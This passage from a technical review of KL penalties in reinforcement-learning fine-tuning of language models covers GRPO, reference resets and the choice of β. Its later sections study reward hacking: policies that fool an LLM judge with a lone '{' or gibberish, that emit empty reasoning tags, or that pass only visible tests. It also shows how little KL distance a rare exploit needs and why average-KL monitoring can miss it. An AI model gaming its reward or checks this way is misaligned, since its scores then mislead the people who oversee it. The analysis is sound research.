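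The rule also raises the penalty as the reward gradient disappears, which further increases the penalty's share of the update. *EXPO* partly offsets this by sampling problems according to a bell curve centred on a 50% success rate. A problem that the policy always solves is sampled about 36% as often as one it solves half the time, so saturated groups become less common but remain in training.

The results give only weak support for the adaptive coefficient. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the paper measured how often at least one of 32 attempts was correct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks:

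| Method | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed β = 0.02 | 74.04% |
| Adaptive β only | 75.16% |
| Problem sampling only | 76.29% |
| Both | 76.70% |

With the adaptive coefficient alone, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 63.33% to 73.33%, which is three more of its 30 problems solved. Scores on two other benchmarks did not change, and scores on three fell slightly. Adding the adaptive coefficient to the sampling method raised the average by only 0.41 points.

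The comparison also can't separate the effect of adapting the coefficient from the effect of lowering it, because every coefficient the rule can produce is below the baseline's 0.02. A fixed β of about 0.015 might have done as well. Lin and colleagues suggest adjusting the coefficient for individual outputs or tokens as a next step, which would at least allow solved and unsolved prompts in the same batch to have different penalties.

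Developers can also set β separately for each kind of task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a relatively weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in mathematics. It does not give the coefficients or compare them, so it supports varying β by domain but not any particular setting.

One plausible reason to set the coefficient by domain is that the rewards come from different sources. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences in a single stage. It scored reasoning and agent tasks with rules, and general tasks with a language model that followed a written rubric for each prompt. Like learned reward models, this judge is less reliable on unfamiliar text. A domain-specific coefficient can restrain the policy where the judge is less reliable without penalizing new ways of solving equations.

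Setting β to zero for mathematics doesn't completely remove the penalty's effect on mathematical answers, because the penalty on general prompts still affects the shared parameters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses the weighted k3 estimator, so its findings about strength may not apply to GRPO's original penalty, which the paper identifies as a cause of unstable training.

### When the penalty takes over a long run

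Over a long run, the policy can move far from a fixed reference, so even a small β can eventually produce a substantial pull back toward it. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek dealt with this in training R1-Zero, which used reinforcement learning alone. The run lasted 10,400 steps with β = 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps.

According to the paper, a policy trained for thousands of steps can diverge greatly from its starting point, and updating the reference balances freedom to explore against stability. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This shows that large gains are possible while resetting the reference often, but the paper does not compare this run with one that kept the original reference, so it is unclear whether the resets caused the gains.

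NVIDIA studied resets in more detail in two papers on prolonged training, *ProRL* and *Scaling Up RL*. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained it on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, with k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001.

When the KL term came to dominate the loss, ProRL used a *hard reset*, which replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimiser's stored averages. The researchers had no fixed schedule for resets. They reset when scores on held-out problems fell sharply or stopped improving, sometimes after a sudden rise in KL.

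The whole recipe had eight consecutive runs:

| Run | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Four task types, 16 outputs per prompt; validation scores eventually became unstable |
| 2 | Hard reset, same setup; scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction following; the model later began repeating answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Added a penalty for outputs that did not end properly |
| 6 and 7 | Raised the number of outputs per prompt to 32, with two hard resets |
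| 8 | Extended the context window to 16,000 tokens and returned to 16 outputs per prompt |

The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours. *Scaling Up RL* describes it as lasting "hundreds of thousands of steps", but it is unclear what counts as a step. On the 32 GPUs used, 16,000 GPU-hours is 500 hours, so 200,000 steps would take nine seconds each. That seems too short to process a full batch of 256 prompts with 16 long outputs each, so a step is probably something smaller.

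Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 54.8 on logic puzzles, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in instruction following. Part of the logic gain came from better formatting, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The gains reflect the whole recipe, including new data, changed rewards and more outputs per prompt.

The step from run 1 to run 2 is better evidence that the reset itself helped, because the training setup stayed the same. When run 1 continued without a reset, its score on Codeforces, a set of programming-competition problems, dropped sharply. After a hard reset, training recovered and validation scores continued to rise.

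Even this comparison changes both the reference model and the optimiser state. Clearing Adam's averages removes old momentum and old estimates of gradient size, which could restore stability without any change to the reference model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes one baseline that changes only the reference in the KL term and another that resets the optimiser and value network but keeps the KL term unchanged. A similar pair of runs would show which part of NVIDIA's reset mattered.

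The researchers still found the penalty useful in a separate comparison, where GRPO without it quickly lost variety in its outputs. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced this loss of variety, as did DAPO's looser clipping and an adaptive entropy bonus. The final recipe combined the looser clipping with the KL penalty and used resets to keep the penalty from building up.

### Too much distance or too little reward?

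In NVIDIA's runs, the KL term grew because the policy had moved away from its reference, not because the reward had saturated. The researchers used dynamic sampling, so the groups left in each batch still supplied a reward gradient. In a saturated run that gradient is gone, so the penalty can dominate even when the policy is still close to the reference.

| | Accumulated distance | Reward saturation |
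|---|---|---|
| Groups with mixed rewards | still common | rare |
| Reward gradient | present | close to zero |
| KL from the reference | large, often growing | may be large or small |
| After a reset | the reward again drives the updates | almost no gradient remains |
| More useful response | a reset or a smaller β | harder prompts, or an end to training |

A reset makes the policy and the reference identical, so the penalty's gradient drops to zero. In a saturated run, this stops the pull back toward the old reference but doesn't give the model anything new to learn. The policy stays roughly where it is until a rare failure, sampling noise or another term in the objective moves it.

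The loss value is a poor guide to which situation a run is in. GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so on fresh samples the reward part of the loss is close to zero even when its gradient is large. The KL term can therefore make up nearly all of the logged loss in a run that is learning normally. *Scaling Up RL* reports shrinking updates as well as a dominant KL term, but it doesn't compare the sizes of the reward and KL gradients. Measuring them separately, along with the share of mixed groups, would distinguish the cases.

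A growing distance from the reference model is not by itself a sign of trouble. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, an open model, trained without a KL penalty. The KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing over about a million outputs, and he describes the curves as healthy.

### What a reset gives up

Each reset makes the distance already travelled free. The effect on the optimum follows from the closed-form solution. If training reaches the optimum in every period, then after n periods with the same β the policy is

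π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( n · r(y) / β )

where π_ref is still the original reference. This is the optimum for a single run with the coefficient β/n. With β = 1 and an original success rate of 20%, the success rate rises to 40% in the first period, then to 65%, 83% and 93%. A fixed reference would have held it at 40%.

This is also the reasoning behind the β/i schedule in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In theory the schedule and the resets have the same optimum in each round, but in practice the schedule did not match the resets when the reward was learned. Runs rarely reach the optimum before a reset, so the new reference model also includes any side effects of training since the previous reset.

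In the example with two correct styles, suppose the policy drifts from an even split to nine to one in four equal stages, with a reset after each:

| Change in the first style's probability | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.026 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.368 |

The distance the penalty measures never exceeds 0.037 nats, a tenth of the policy's final distance from the original model. If the reward saturates after the last reset, the penalty will keep the policy near the nine-to-one split instead of restoring the even one. It can still slow further change, but it no longer pulls the policy back toward behaviour it lost before the reset.

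Developers sometimes want a model to move away from its original behavior. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to use fewer reasoning tokens, which requires them to move away from their original, longer answers. But a model that changes too quickly may learn to stop early and forget how to reason. The paper therefore refreshes the reference model at regular intervals, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. As the interval gets shorter, the penalty becomes more like a limit on the size of each update.

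Early work reset the reference model for a different reason. *DeepSeekMath* tested an iterative version of GRPO that, in each round, retrained the reward model on the current policy's outputs and then made that policy the new reference. Two rounds improved the results, with most of the gain in the first. Because the new reward model had been trained on outputs from the current policy, there was less reason to hold the policy near its original outputs. But the reference and the reward model changed together, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of the reset.

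*ARMOR* (2026) uses the best model found so far as the reference. In a saturated run, this would pull the policy toward its best checkpoint instead of the model it started from. The paper still found that KL penalties in the usual range (β up to 0.1, by its account) did not make training both stable and steadily better. Its explanation is that the penalty
penalizes the policy for producing outputs that are rare under the reference, but not for abandoning valid outputs that the reference does produce.

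That explanation is slightly too strong. In the two-style example, abandoning one style completely still produces a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But that is the maximum, and with β = 0.001 the penalty subtracts only 0.0007 from the reward. A better reference therefore doesn't guarantee that a small penalty will preserve all of the reference's useful behaviour.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists as open questions when to update the reference model and whether to use a fixed or moving one. Developers who reset the reference can still keep a copy of the original model and log the policy's distance from it. This wouldn't restrain the policy, but it would show drift that the penalty no longer measures.

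## Why did reasoning recipes drop the penalty, and what followed?

Resetting the reference model keeps the penalty but stops it from building up. Many developers of reasoning models instead removed the penalty by setting β to 0, which is simpler. Three papers from March 2025 argued for this, mainly on grounds of reward, compute and distance from the reference model.

### The reasons they gave

*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a model is trained to write long chains of reasoning. Training on human preferences is meant to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far anyway.

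How strongly the penalty restricts the model depends on β. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token answer with a drift of 0.01 nats per token, the penalty at β = 0.04 was larger than the reward for a correct answer. It would be only 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 0.01 at β = 0.0001. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned to reason at length with β = 0.001, although resets of its reference model repeatedly cleared the accumulated distance between the two models.

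*DAPO* did not test removing the KL penalty separately. Its results table adds the other techniques one at a time, with accuracy on AIME 2024 rising from 30% for plain GRPO to 50% for the full recipe.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO, argues that a rule that checks the final answer, unlike a learned reward model, does not become less accurate on unfamiliar text. It concludes that developers can drop the KL term, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs and may improve results. The paper assumes β = 0 throughout, so it does not compare training with and without the penalty.

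This argument covers only one of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty. A rule-based reward doesn't keep outputs varied, and one based only on the final answer doesn't keep the reasoning coherent either.

The argument for dropping the penalty also applies only when the checker is hard to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small language model judged whether answers matched the correct ones. The policy learned to pass by writing a single character such as "{" or long stretches of meaningless text, and training eventually collapsed. Rule-based rewards can fail too. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, a rule rewarded outputs for having the right format, and the policy sometimes produced an empty reasoning section followed by an answer. Adding a length reward led some outputs to just repeat the empty tags.

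The early recipes without a penalty used very narrow rewards. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a matching final answer and 0 for anything else, and excluded multiple-choice and proof problems because they are hard to check with a rule. *DAPO* rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer. These choices probably limited exploitation of the reward as much as using rules in general did.

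The remaining argument for dropping the penalty is that it saves memory and computation. The reference model has to stay in memory and process every sampled output. A 32-billion-parameter reference model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 64 GB. Training the policy with Adam takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB, so in GRPO the reference model adds about an eighth to the memory needed. Its forward pass adds about a third to the computation of each update, though generating the outputs often takes longer than updating on them.

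Dropping the reference model saved less in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which used PPO and therefore also trained a critic about as large as the policy. By the same estimate, the reference model would have been only about 6% of the total. *GPG* (Chu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) went further with Group Policy Gradient, a method that has no critic, reference model, KL term or clipping.

### Runs that changed only the penalty

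*Open-Reasoner-Zero* tested removing the KL penalty on its 7-billion-parameter model, comparing PPO with a KL term in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. According to *Recent reasoning research*, a review in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, training was most stable and final performance best with neither. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* adds that the KL term had significantly restricted the growth of response length. These results directly support *DAPO*'s argument, at least for a model that starts with no reasoning training.

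The Skywork experiment, in which the penalty pulled the policy almost back to the reference model, also changed only β. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and used k3 in the loss with β = 0.001. After seeing this pull in the second stage of training, the Skywork team trained its released models with β = 0. The balance-point calculations predict a much weaker pull at β = 0.001. The pull may have been stronger than predicted because the reward gradient was noisy while the penalty acted steadily in one direction.

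NVIDIA's researchers reached the opposite conclusion in their work on prolonged training, using a smaller model from the same family. But their β was ten times smaller, and they periodically reset the reference to a more recent copy of the policy. The two results are compatible if the penalty is too strong for a long run with a fixed reference and β = 0.001, but not with a periodically reset reference and β = 0.0001.

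In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty hardly changed the results. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 41.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training, 53.4% after GRPO with the penalty and 54.0% after GRPO without it. About two-thirds of the 0.6-point gain came from one benchmark of rewritten grade-school problems, and the AIME score fell slightly. Outputs were about 2% longer without the penalty. The paper calls the penalty critical to preserving the base model's capabilities, but these five benchmarks cover only mathematics, which the model was trained on, so they don't test whether it kept its other capabilities.

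*APO* (2025) tested the effect of the penalty over a longer stretch of training and on other abilities, using a multimodal model, which takes images as well as text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on reasoning for most of the run, but its reasoning scores later declined while those of the penalised model kept rising. The penalised model was also consistently better on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the decline to forgetting as the policy moved further from the reference.

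Chu and colleagues also report that adding a distribution constraint hurt Group Policy Gradient, but the table they cite compares ways of normalising the reward and has no scores with a KL term. Their main results suggest that removing the KL penalty made little difference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO averaged 43.7% over five mathematics benchmarks, and the simplest version of their method, which also drops clipping and division by the standard deviation, averaged 43.9%. Most of the method's advantage came from a separate correction for zero-variance groups, which raised the average to 47.8%.

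Removing the penalty helped in two mathematics experiments, made little difference in a third, and caused training to collapse in the visual-spatial experiment described earlier. The penalty's effect therefore seems to depend on the task, the length of the run and β, so a gain in mathematics is weak evidence that removing the penalty would help in other settings.

### Problems that stay unsolved without the penalty

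If the penalty prevents large changes, removing it should help most on problems that the starting model almost never solves. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tested this in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They called a problem hard if the starting model solved it less than 10% of the time. A hard problem was *unlearnable* if the policy occasionally solved it during training but still had a success rate below 10% over 32 attempts at the end.

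Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained three times on the easier levels of MATH, and only problems with consistent results across the runs were kept. About 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable and 26% were learnable. For another 24%, there was at least one run in which the model never produced a correct answer.

Correct answers to the unlearnable problems were about as probable under the reference model as correct answers to other problems. The researchers checked this because the KL penalty might cancel the reward's push toward answers that were especially improbable under the reference model. Training without the KL term also left rewards on the unlearnable problems low, and the gap between these and the rewards on learnable problems stayed about the same. Looser clipping did not help either.

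This is evidence that the penalty does not cause the failures on hard problems. However, the paper's training details omit β, and removing a very weak penalty would change little. The result fits the earlier theory. Moving from a 1% success rate to certainty requires 4.6 nats of KL divergence, which reduces the reward by only 0.0046 at β = 0.001.

Chen and colleagues instead trace the problem to how the model represents these examples. The gradients from their correct answers had little in common with gradients from other problems, so progress on those problems did not transfer. Fine-tuning directly on a larger model's correct solutions did not help, and neither did using groups of 64 outputs.

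The baseline discarded zero-variance groups, so the penalty acted only on prompts with mixed rewards. The experiment therefore did not test the penalty on problems the policy had already mastered.

### A collapse with a different kind of penalty

The most severe failure without a KL term is in *Target Policy Optimization*, which trained small transformers from scratch to reverse a sequence of tokens, with a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. The table shows the share of sequences with at least one mistake after training with GRPO.

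| Sequence length | β = 0.04 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | above 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | above 95% |

However, this penalty measures distance from the policy that sampled the current batch, so the collapse at β = 0 is not evidence for a fixed reference. It shows that GRPO can collapse without this penalty when it takes several gradient steps on the same outputs. On the first step, the current policy is identical to the sampling policy, so the penalty has no gradient. On later steps, the penalty keeps the current policy from moving too far from the sampling policy.

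That also explains why *Open-Reasoner-Zero* could be stable without a KL term. It made exactly one policy update per batch, so a penalty toward the sampling policy would have had no divergence to correct.

The paper also tested what zero-variance groups contribute. With sequences of length 8 and 32 outputs per prompt, removing these groups and their KL term from the loss raised the error from 6.3% to 29.7%. The paper suggests that mixed groups first move the shared parameters, and the zero-variance groups then pull the policy back toward the snapshot. But GRPO was erratic in this setting. Reducing the number of passes over each batch from four to two raised the error from 6.3% to 37.6%, so the exact size of the effect of removing the groups may not mean much. Early in training, about 90% of the groups contained only failures, so the experiment mostly concerns prompts the policy could not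 yet solve.

### What happens at saturation with β = 0

In GRPO without a KL penalty, a group of eight correct answers contributes nothing to the update, so it neither restores earlier behaviour nor pushes the policy further from it. In the two-style example, a policy that has come to favour one correct style nine to one keeps that ratio.

Over a short run, dropping the penalty may differ little from keeping a weak one. With β = 0.001 and plain gradient steps, the policy in that example takes about 1,900 steps to return from 90% to 80%, so after a few hundred steps the two recipes would give nearly the same mix of styles, unless Adam had enlarged the penalty's gradient.

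The policy can still move a little after the last mixed group because Adam keeps applying its running average of past gradients. If that average keeps 90% of its value at each step and the average of squared gradients keeps 95%, the remaining movement totals about twelve ordinary steps. Updates from unsolved prompts also change the answers to solved ones through the shared parameters. Without the KL penalty (β = 0), nothing in the objective counteracts this until a solved prompt starts to produce errors.

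Some recipes amplify the remaining reward gradient. Chu and colleagues multiply it by B/(B − M), where B is the batch size and M is the number of examples in zero-variance groups. This undoes the dilution those groups cause when the code averages over the whole batch. In their runs the factor ranged from 1.5 to 4, so between a third and three-quarters of the examples gave no gradient. If only one group in 128 had both correct and incorrect answers, the factor would be 128, and the whole update would come from that group. The update would then reinforce any accidental features of the group's few correct answers at full strength, with no penalty to undo this later.

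PPO behaves differently at saturation because its baseline comes from a critic instead of the group average. With the settings in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. If every answer is correct and the critic predicts 0.98, each token has an advantage of 0.02 before normalisation. The recipe then normalises advantages across the batch. If every answer in the batch is correct, advantages differ only through the critic's prediction errors, and normalisation scales these differences up to the usual size.

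These updates average to roughly zero because the critic makes its prediction before the policy chooses the next token. The policy would therefore wander at random rather than drift in one direction. A KL penalty would limit how far it wandered, but with β = 0, only the return of wrong answers would limit it. This prediction follows from the formulas, but *Open-Reasoner-Zero* did not observe it. The paper chose enough varied and difficult data to avoid saturation.

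### What still limits movement

*DAPO* clips the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28; the usual upper limit is 1.2. A token that starts at 1% and rises to the limit in each of ten batches reaches about 12%, compared with 6% under the usual limit. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, clipping did not restrain the policy, because with one update per batch the ratio is always 1 when the code computes the gradient.

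Both recipes used a small learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Under a steady gradient, Adam moves each parameter by about the learning rate at every update, so 1,100 updates could move a parameter by about 0.0011. This limits how far each parameter moves, but small changes to many parameters can still alter behaviour considerably.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* removed problems that a model solved too often or never. After 1,100 steps, it selected about 13,000 problems that the 32-billion-parameter model had solved fewer than four times in 64 attempts, and trained on those for another 100 steps while lowering the learning rate. It also sampled 64 outputs per prompt. At a success rate of 99%, about 47% of groups of 64 contain both successes and failures, compared with 8% of groups of eight, so the larger groups provide a reward gradient for longer.

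Filtering during training takes more compute. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEEPS*, compared ordinary GRPO with dynamic sampling on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Dynamic sampling generated 1.26 million outputs, compared with 573,000 for ordinary GRPO, and raised the average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 37.0 to 38.0. Their own method predicts which prompts will give mixed rewards before generating outputs, and it reached 39.2 with no extra outputs.

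The method also keeps solved prompts in the pool and occasionally retries them. This matters more when β = 0, because the reward can correct a lost skill only if the policy attempts the problem again and fails. Permanently discarding solved prompts removes any direct way to detect the loss.

Early stopping lets a developer keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. In the *APO* experiment, this could have captured the early gain without the later decline in reasoning. But the validation set has to measure whatever might deteriorate. A mathematics score would not have shown that the unpenalised model was worse on general benchmarks. Another reason to watch held-out problems is that when Chen and colleagues trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly rose while validation performance dropped.

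All four measures limit how fast or how long the policy moves. None of them pulls it back toward the starting model.

### Practice in 2026

In May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* listed six recipes that had dropped the KL loss, including Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that had kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. Published work has remained divided since then. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.0. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter reasoning model with the penalty in one stage and without it in the next.

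| Work | Training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | reasoning, agent and general tasks | strength varies by domain |
| Tang and colleagues, first stage | reasoning, from a base model | kept |
| Tang and colleagues, second stage | reasoning, after self-distillation | removed |
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | long interactive tasks | β = 0.0001 |
| Lin and colleagues | mathematics | β rises with accuracy, up to 0.018 |
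| *ReviewGuard* | reviews of scientific papers | β = 0.1 |
| *DeepTool* | reasoning with tools | β = 0 |
| *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* | a comparison with supervised fine-tuning | β = 0 |

These works show that the penalty is still used, including for mathematics, but they are too unrepresentative a sample to estimate what share of developers use it.

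Practice also varies within organisations. The Allen Institute for AI's open-instruct library applies a fixed penalty, but the run Lambert shows on the institute's OLMo-2-7B had none. The Chinese company Moonshot chose something between the two for Kimi k1.5 in early 2025. Interconnects describes the Kimi algorithm as a variant of online policy mirror descent, a family of methods that limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version in each round.

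*DeepSeek-V3.2* does not publish its KL coefficients, and *DAPO* said in 2025 that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 reasoning model concealed key training details. Without such details, it is hard to know whether the leading closed models follow the same practice as the open ones.

*Ring-Zero* is the most informative case because Tang and colleagues kept the penalty for the stage that started from a base model, the reverse of a common recommendation. When they tried training a smaller base model, Ling-2.5-flash-Base, without the penalty, the reward crashed. Interconnects agrees with dropping the penalty when training starts from a base model, which has to change a great deal to become a reasoning model, but suggests that it may still help a model already trained to follow instructions.

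Other choices in *Ring-Zero*'s first stage probably explain why it needed the penalty. Ordinary clipping stops the gradient for a token whose probability has already changed too much. *Ring-Zero* instead caps the token's weight and lets its gradient through, so that rare reasoning steps can become common quickly. It also sums the loss over all tokens, which gives long answers more influence. Both choices encourage large changes, and they made training more sensitive to small numerical differences between the software that generates outputs and the software that updates the model.

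Before the second stage, the researchers took the shortest correct answers from the trained policy, removed redundant passages and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. The resulting model could already reason and had much smaller numerical differences. They then averaged the loss over each answer's length and removed the penalty because they thought it would needlessly restrict exploration. They changed several things at once, so the second stage does not show that removing the penalty improved results.

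## Does the penalty stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward?

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Recipes that set β to 0 mostly use rewards that are hard to exploit, but many other rewards have flaws that a model can exploit. For example, a test suite may pass a program that handles only the visible tests.

Since its first uses, the KL penalty has been meant to keep the policy near outputs on which the reward is reliable. The reference model would rarely write most exploits, so they usually incur a large penalty. A policy that always writes the same output has a KL divergence from the reference model of 13.8 nats if the reference model gives that output a probability of one in a million, compared with 1.6 nats if the probability is 20%.

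How much protection this gives depends on β and on whether honest outputs earn the reward too.

### When the exploit earns full marks

Suppose the reference model solves a prompt honestly 20% of the time and exploits the checker 0.1% of the time. Both kinds of output earn a reward of 1, so the closed-form optimum keeps their ratio. Exploits make up about one in 200 accepted outputs before training, and they still do once all of the model's outputs pass the checker. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, prove that this share is the same for every positive β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the optimum as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Equal rewards provide no evidence about which outputs are honest, so the update leaves the prior ratio unchanged.

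If training has raised the exploit to 90% of outputs by the time the reward saturates, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference model's rate of 0.5%. With β = 0.001 and plain gradient steps, the drop from 90% to 50% takes about 1,000 steps. But if training has eliminated the exploit, the penalty slowly brings it back toward 0.5%.

The share of accepted outputs that are exploits stays constant only within each prompt, so exploitation can still grow across the whole training set. Suppose the reference model solves one prompt honestly 80% of the time and never exploits it, and solves another honestly 0.1% of the time and exploits it 1% of the time. Exploits are 1.2% of all accepted outputs at the start. At saturation they are 91% of outputs on the second prompt and 45% overall, even though the penalty has kept their share of accepted outputs the same on each prompt.

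On some prompts, the exploit may be the only output that gets any reward. If the reference model produces it with probability one in a million, the closed-form optimal policy at β = 0.04 produces it more than 99.99% of the time. With GRPO's own penalty and groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun's formula gives 96%. Keeping the exploit below 1% under the closed-form optimal policy would require a β of about 0.11, over 100 times the 0.001 used in *DeepSeek-R1*.

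With a β of 0.11, the model could still succeed more than 99.9% of the time on a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time. But this β would also keep the probability of an honest solution below 1% if that probability was one in a million under the reference model.

### How little distance a rare exploit needs

A policy can also use an exploit only occasionally, which costs far less. If a behaviour has probability q under the reference model and the policy raises it to α while leaving everything else in proportion, the divergence is

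KL = α · ln(α/q) + (1 − α) · ln( (1 − α)/(1 − q) )

For a rare behaviour, the first term dominates, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses it alone as an approximation. With q at one in a million and α at 1%, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, for a total of about 0.08 nats. The table compares the penalty with the reward gained if the exploit replaces outputs that would have earned nothing.

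| Frequency of the exploit | KL (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.04 | Reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 13.8 | 0.55 | 1 |

The gain exceeds the penalty in every row. At β = 0.001, the penalty would be 40 times smaller still.

A low average KL therefore does not rule out a behaviour that has become 10,000 times as common. Over a 2,000-token output, 0.08 nats is 0.00004 nats per token, which would be hard to distinguish from the effect of ordinary changes in wording. The largest log-ratio in a batch would be more informative, because each exploiting output has a log-ratio of at least 9.2 and a batch of 1,024 outputs would contain about ten of them. This measure is still imperfect, since a long output that does not exploit the reward can also have a log-ratio of several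 nats.

An exploit's rarity offers some protection regardless of β, because the reward can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. If the exploit appears in one output in a million, batches of 1,024 outputs would contain it about once every 980 steps. It might never appear in a short run, but it probably would in a long one, and a weak penalty would then do little to stop it from spreading.

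### Learned rewards and over-optimisation

The early evidence comes from learned reward models, which can give high scores to poor outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a proxy reward model and used a separate "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true objective. As optimisation continued, the proxy score could keep rising while the gold score fell.

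They then varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so its effect was like stopping the run early. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also larger with a penalty, so they set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments.

The relationship they found between distance and true reward has the form

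R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the gain in gold score, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain peaks and then declines, and by the formula it is gone at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn directly from preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Its error was half that of a quadratic fit.

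If the gold score depends only on distance from the reference model, a penalty that pulls an over-optimised policy back past the peak should restore some of the score it lost. This case matters after the task reward saturates, but the prediction is an extrapolation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies as they moved away from the reference model, and a policy moving back toward it may not pass through the same behaviour.

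Rule-based rewards can need a KL penalty too. Mroueh cites Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, as evidence that policies trained with a weak KL penalty exploited rules about constraints such as formatting. This suggests that a stronger penalty helped, at least for rules that a policy can satisfy without doing the task well.

### Penalties, resets and gradient regularisation

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compare several forms of restraint in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that exploits often sit at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the model would lower the score a lot. *Gradient regularisation* steers training away from such peaks by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective:

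J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²

Here J is the expected reward without a KL term, and γ sets the strength. The code estimates the effect by taking a tiny trial step along the gradient, recomputing the gradient and using the difference. The method doesn't need a reference model and doesn't limit how far the policy can move.

The first comparison used summaries of Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the final judge. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human-written summary 17.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 62.2% after GRPO with a tuned fixed penalty, and 78.1% with periodic resets of the reference model added. Resets raised the win rates of two other models by 8 and 16 percentage points but made almost no difference to the fourth, which already won more than 80% of the time without them.

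Weakening the penalty did not reproduce the gain from resets. The β/i schedule described earlier did better than a fixed β, but not as well as resets. A run with β = 0.3 and resets reached roughly the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run with β = 0.06 and no resets, but achieved a much higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model is accurate, while a decaying β lets it move away.

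In the same runs, the reward rose quickly between resets and then plateaued. The gradient shrank only after that, and the reward model's error on the policy's outputs shrank with it. More steps between resets generally gave better results, so training past the plateau was useful, which is evidence against treating that period as pure noise. However, a learned reward gives different scores to different outputs, so the reward gradient had not vanished the way it does in an all-correct GRPO group. The researchers also credit the flatter optimum for the improvement, and their experiment does not separate its effect from that of the pull toward the reference model.

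A second set of runs used the GSM8K word problems to compare a reliable reward with an exploitable one. The reliable reward came from a rule that checked the answer. The exploitable one came from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows true accuracy on the test set for two sizes of policy.

| Regularisation | Rule, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
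|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
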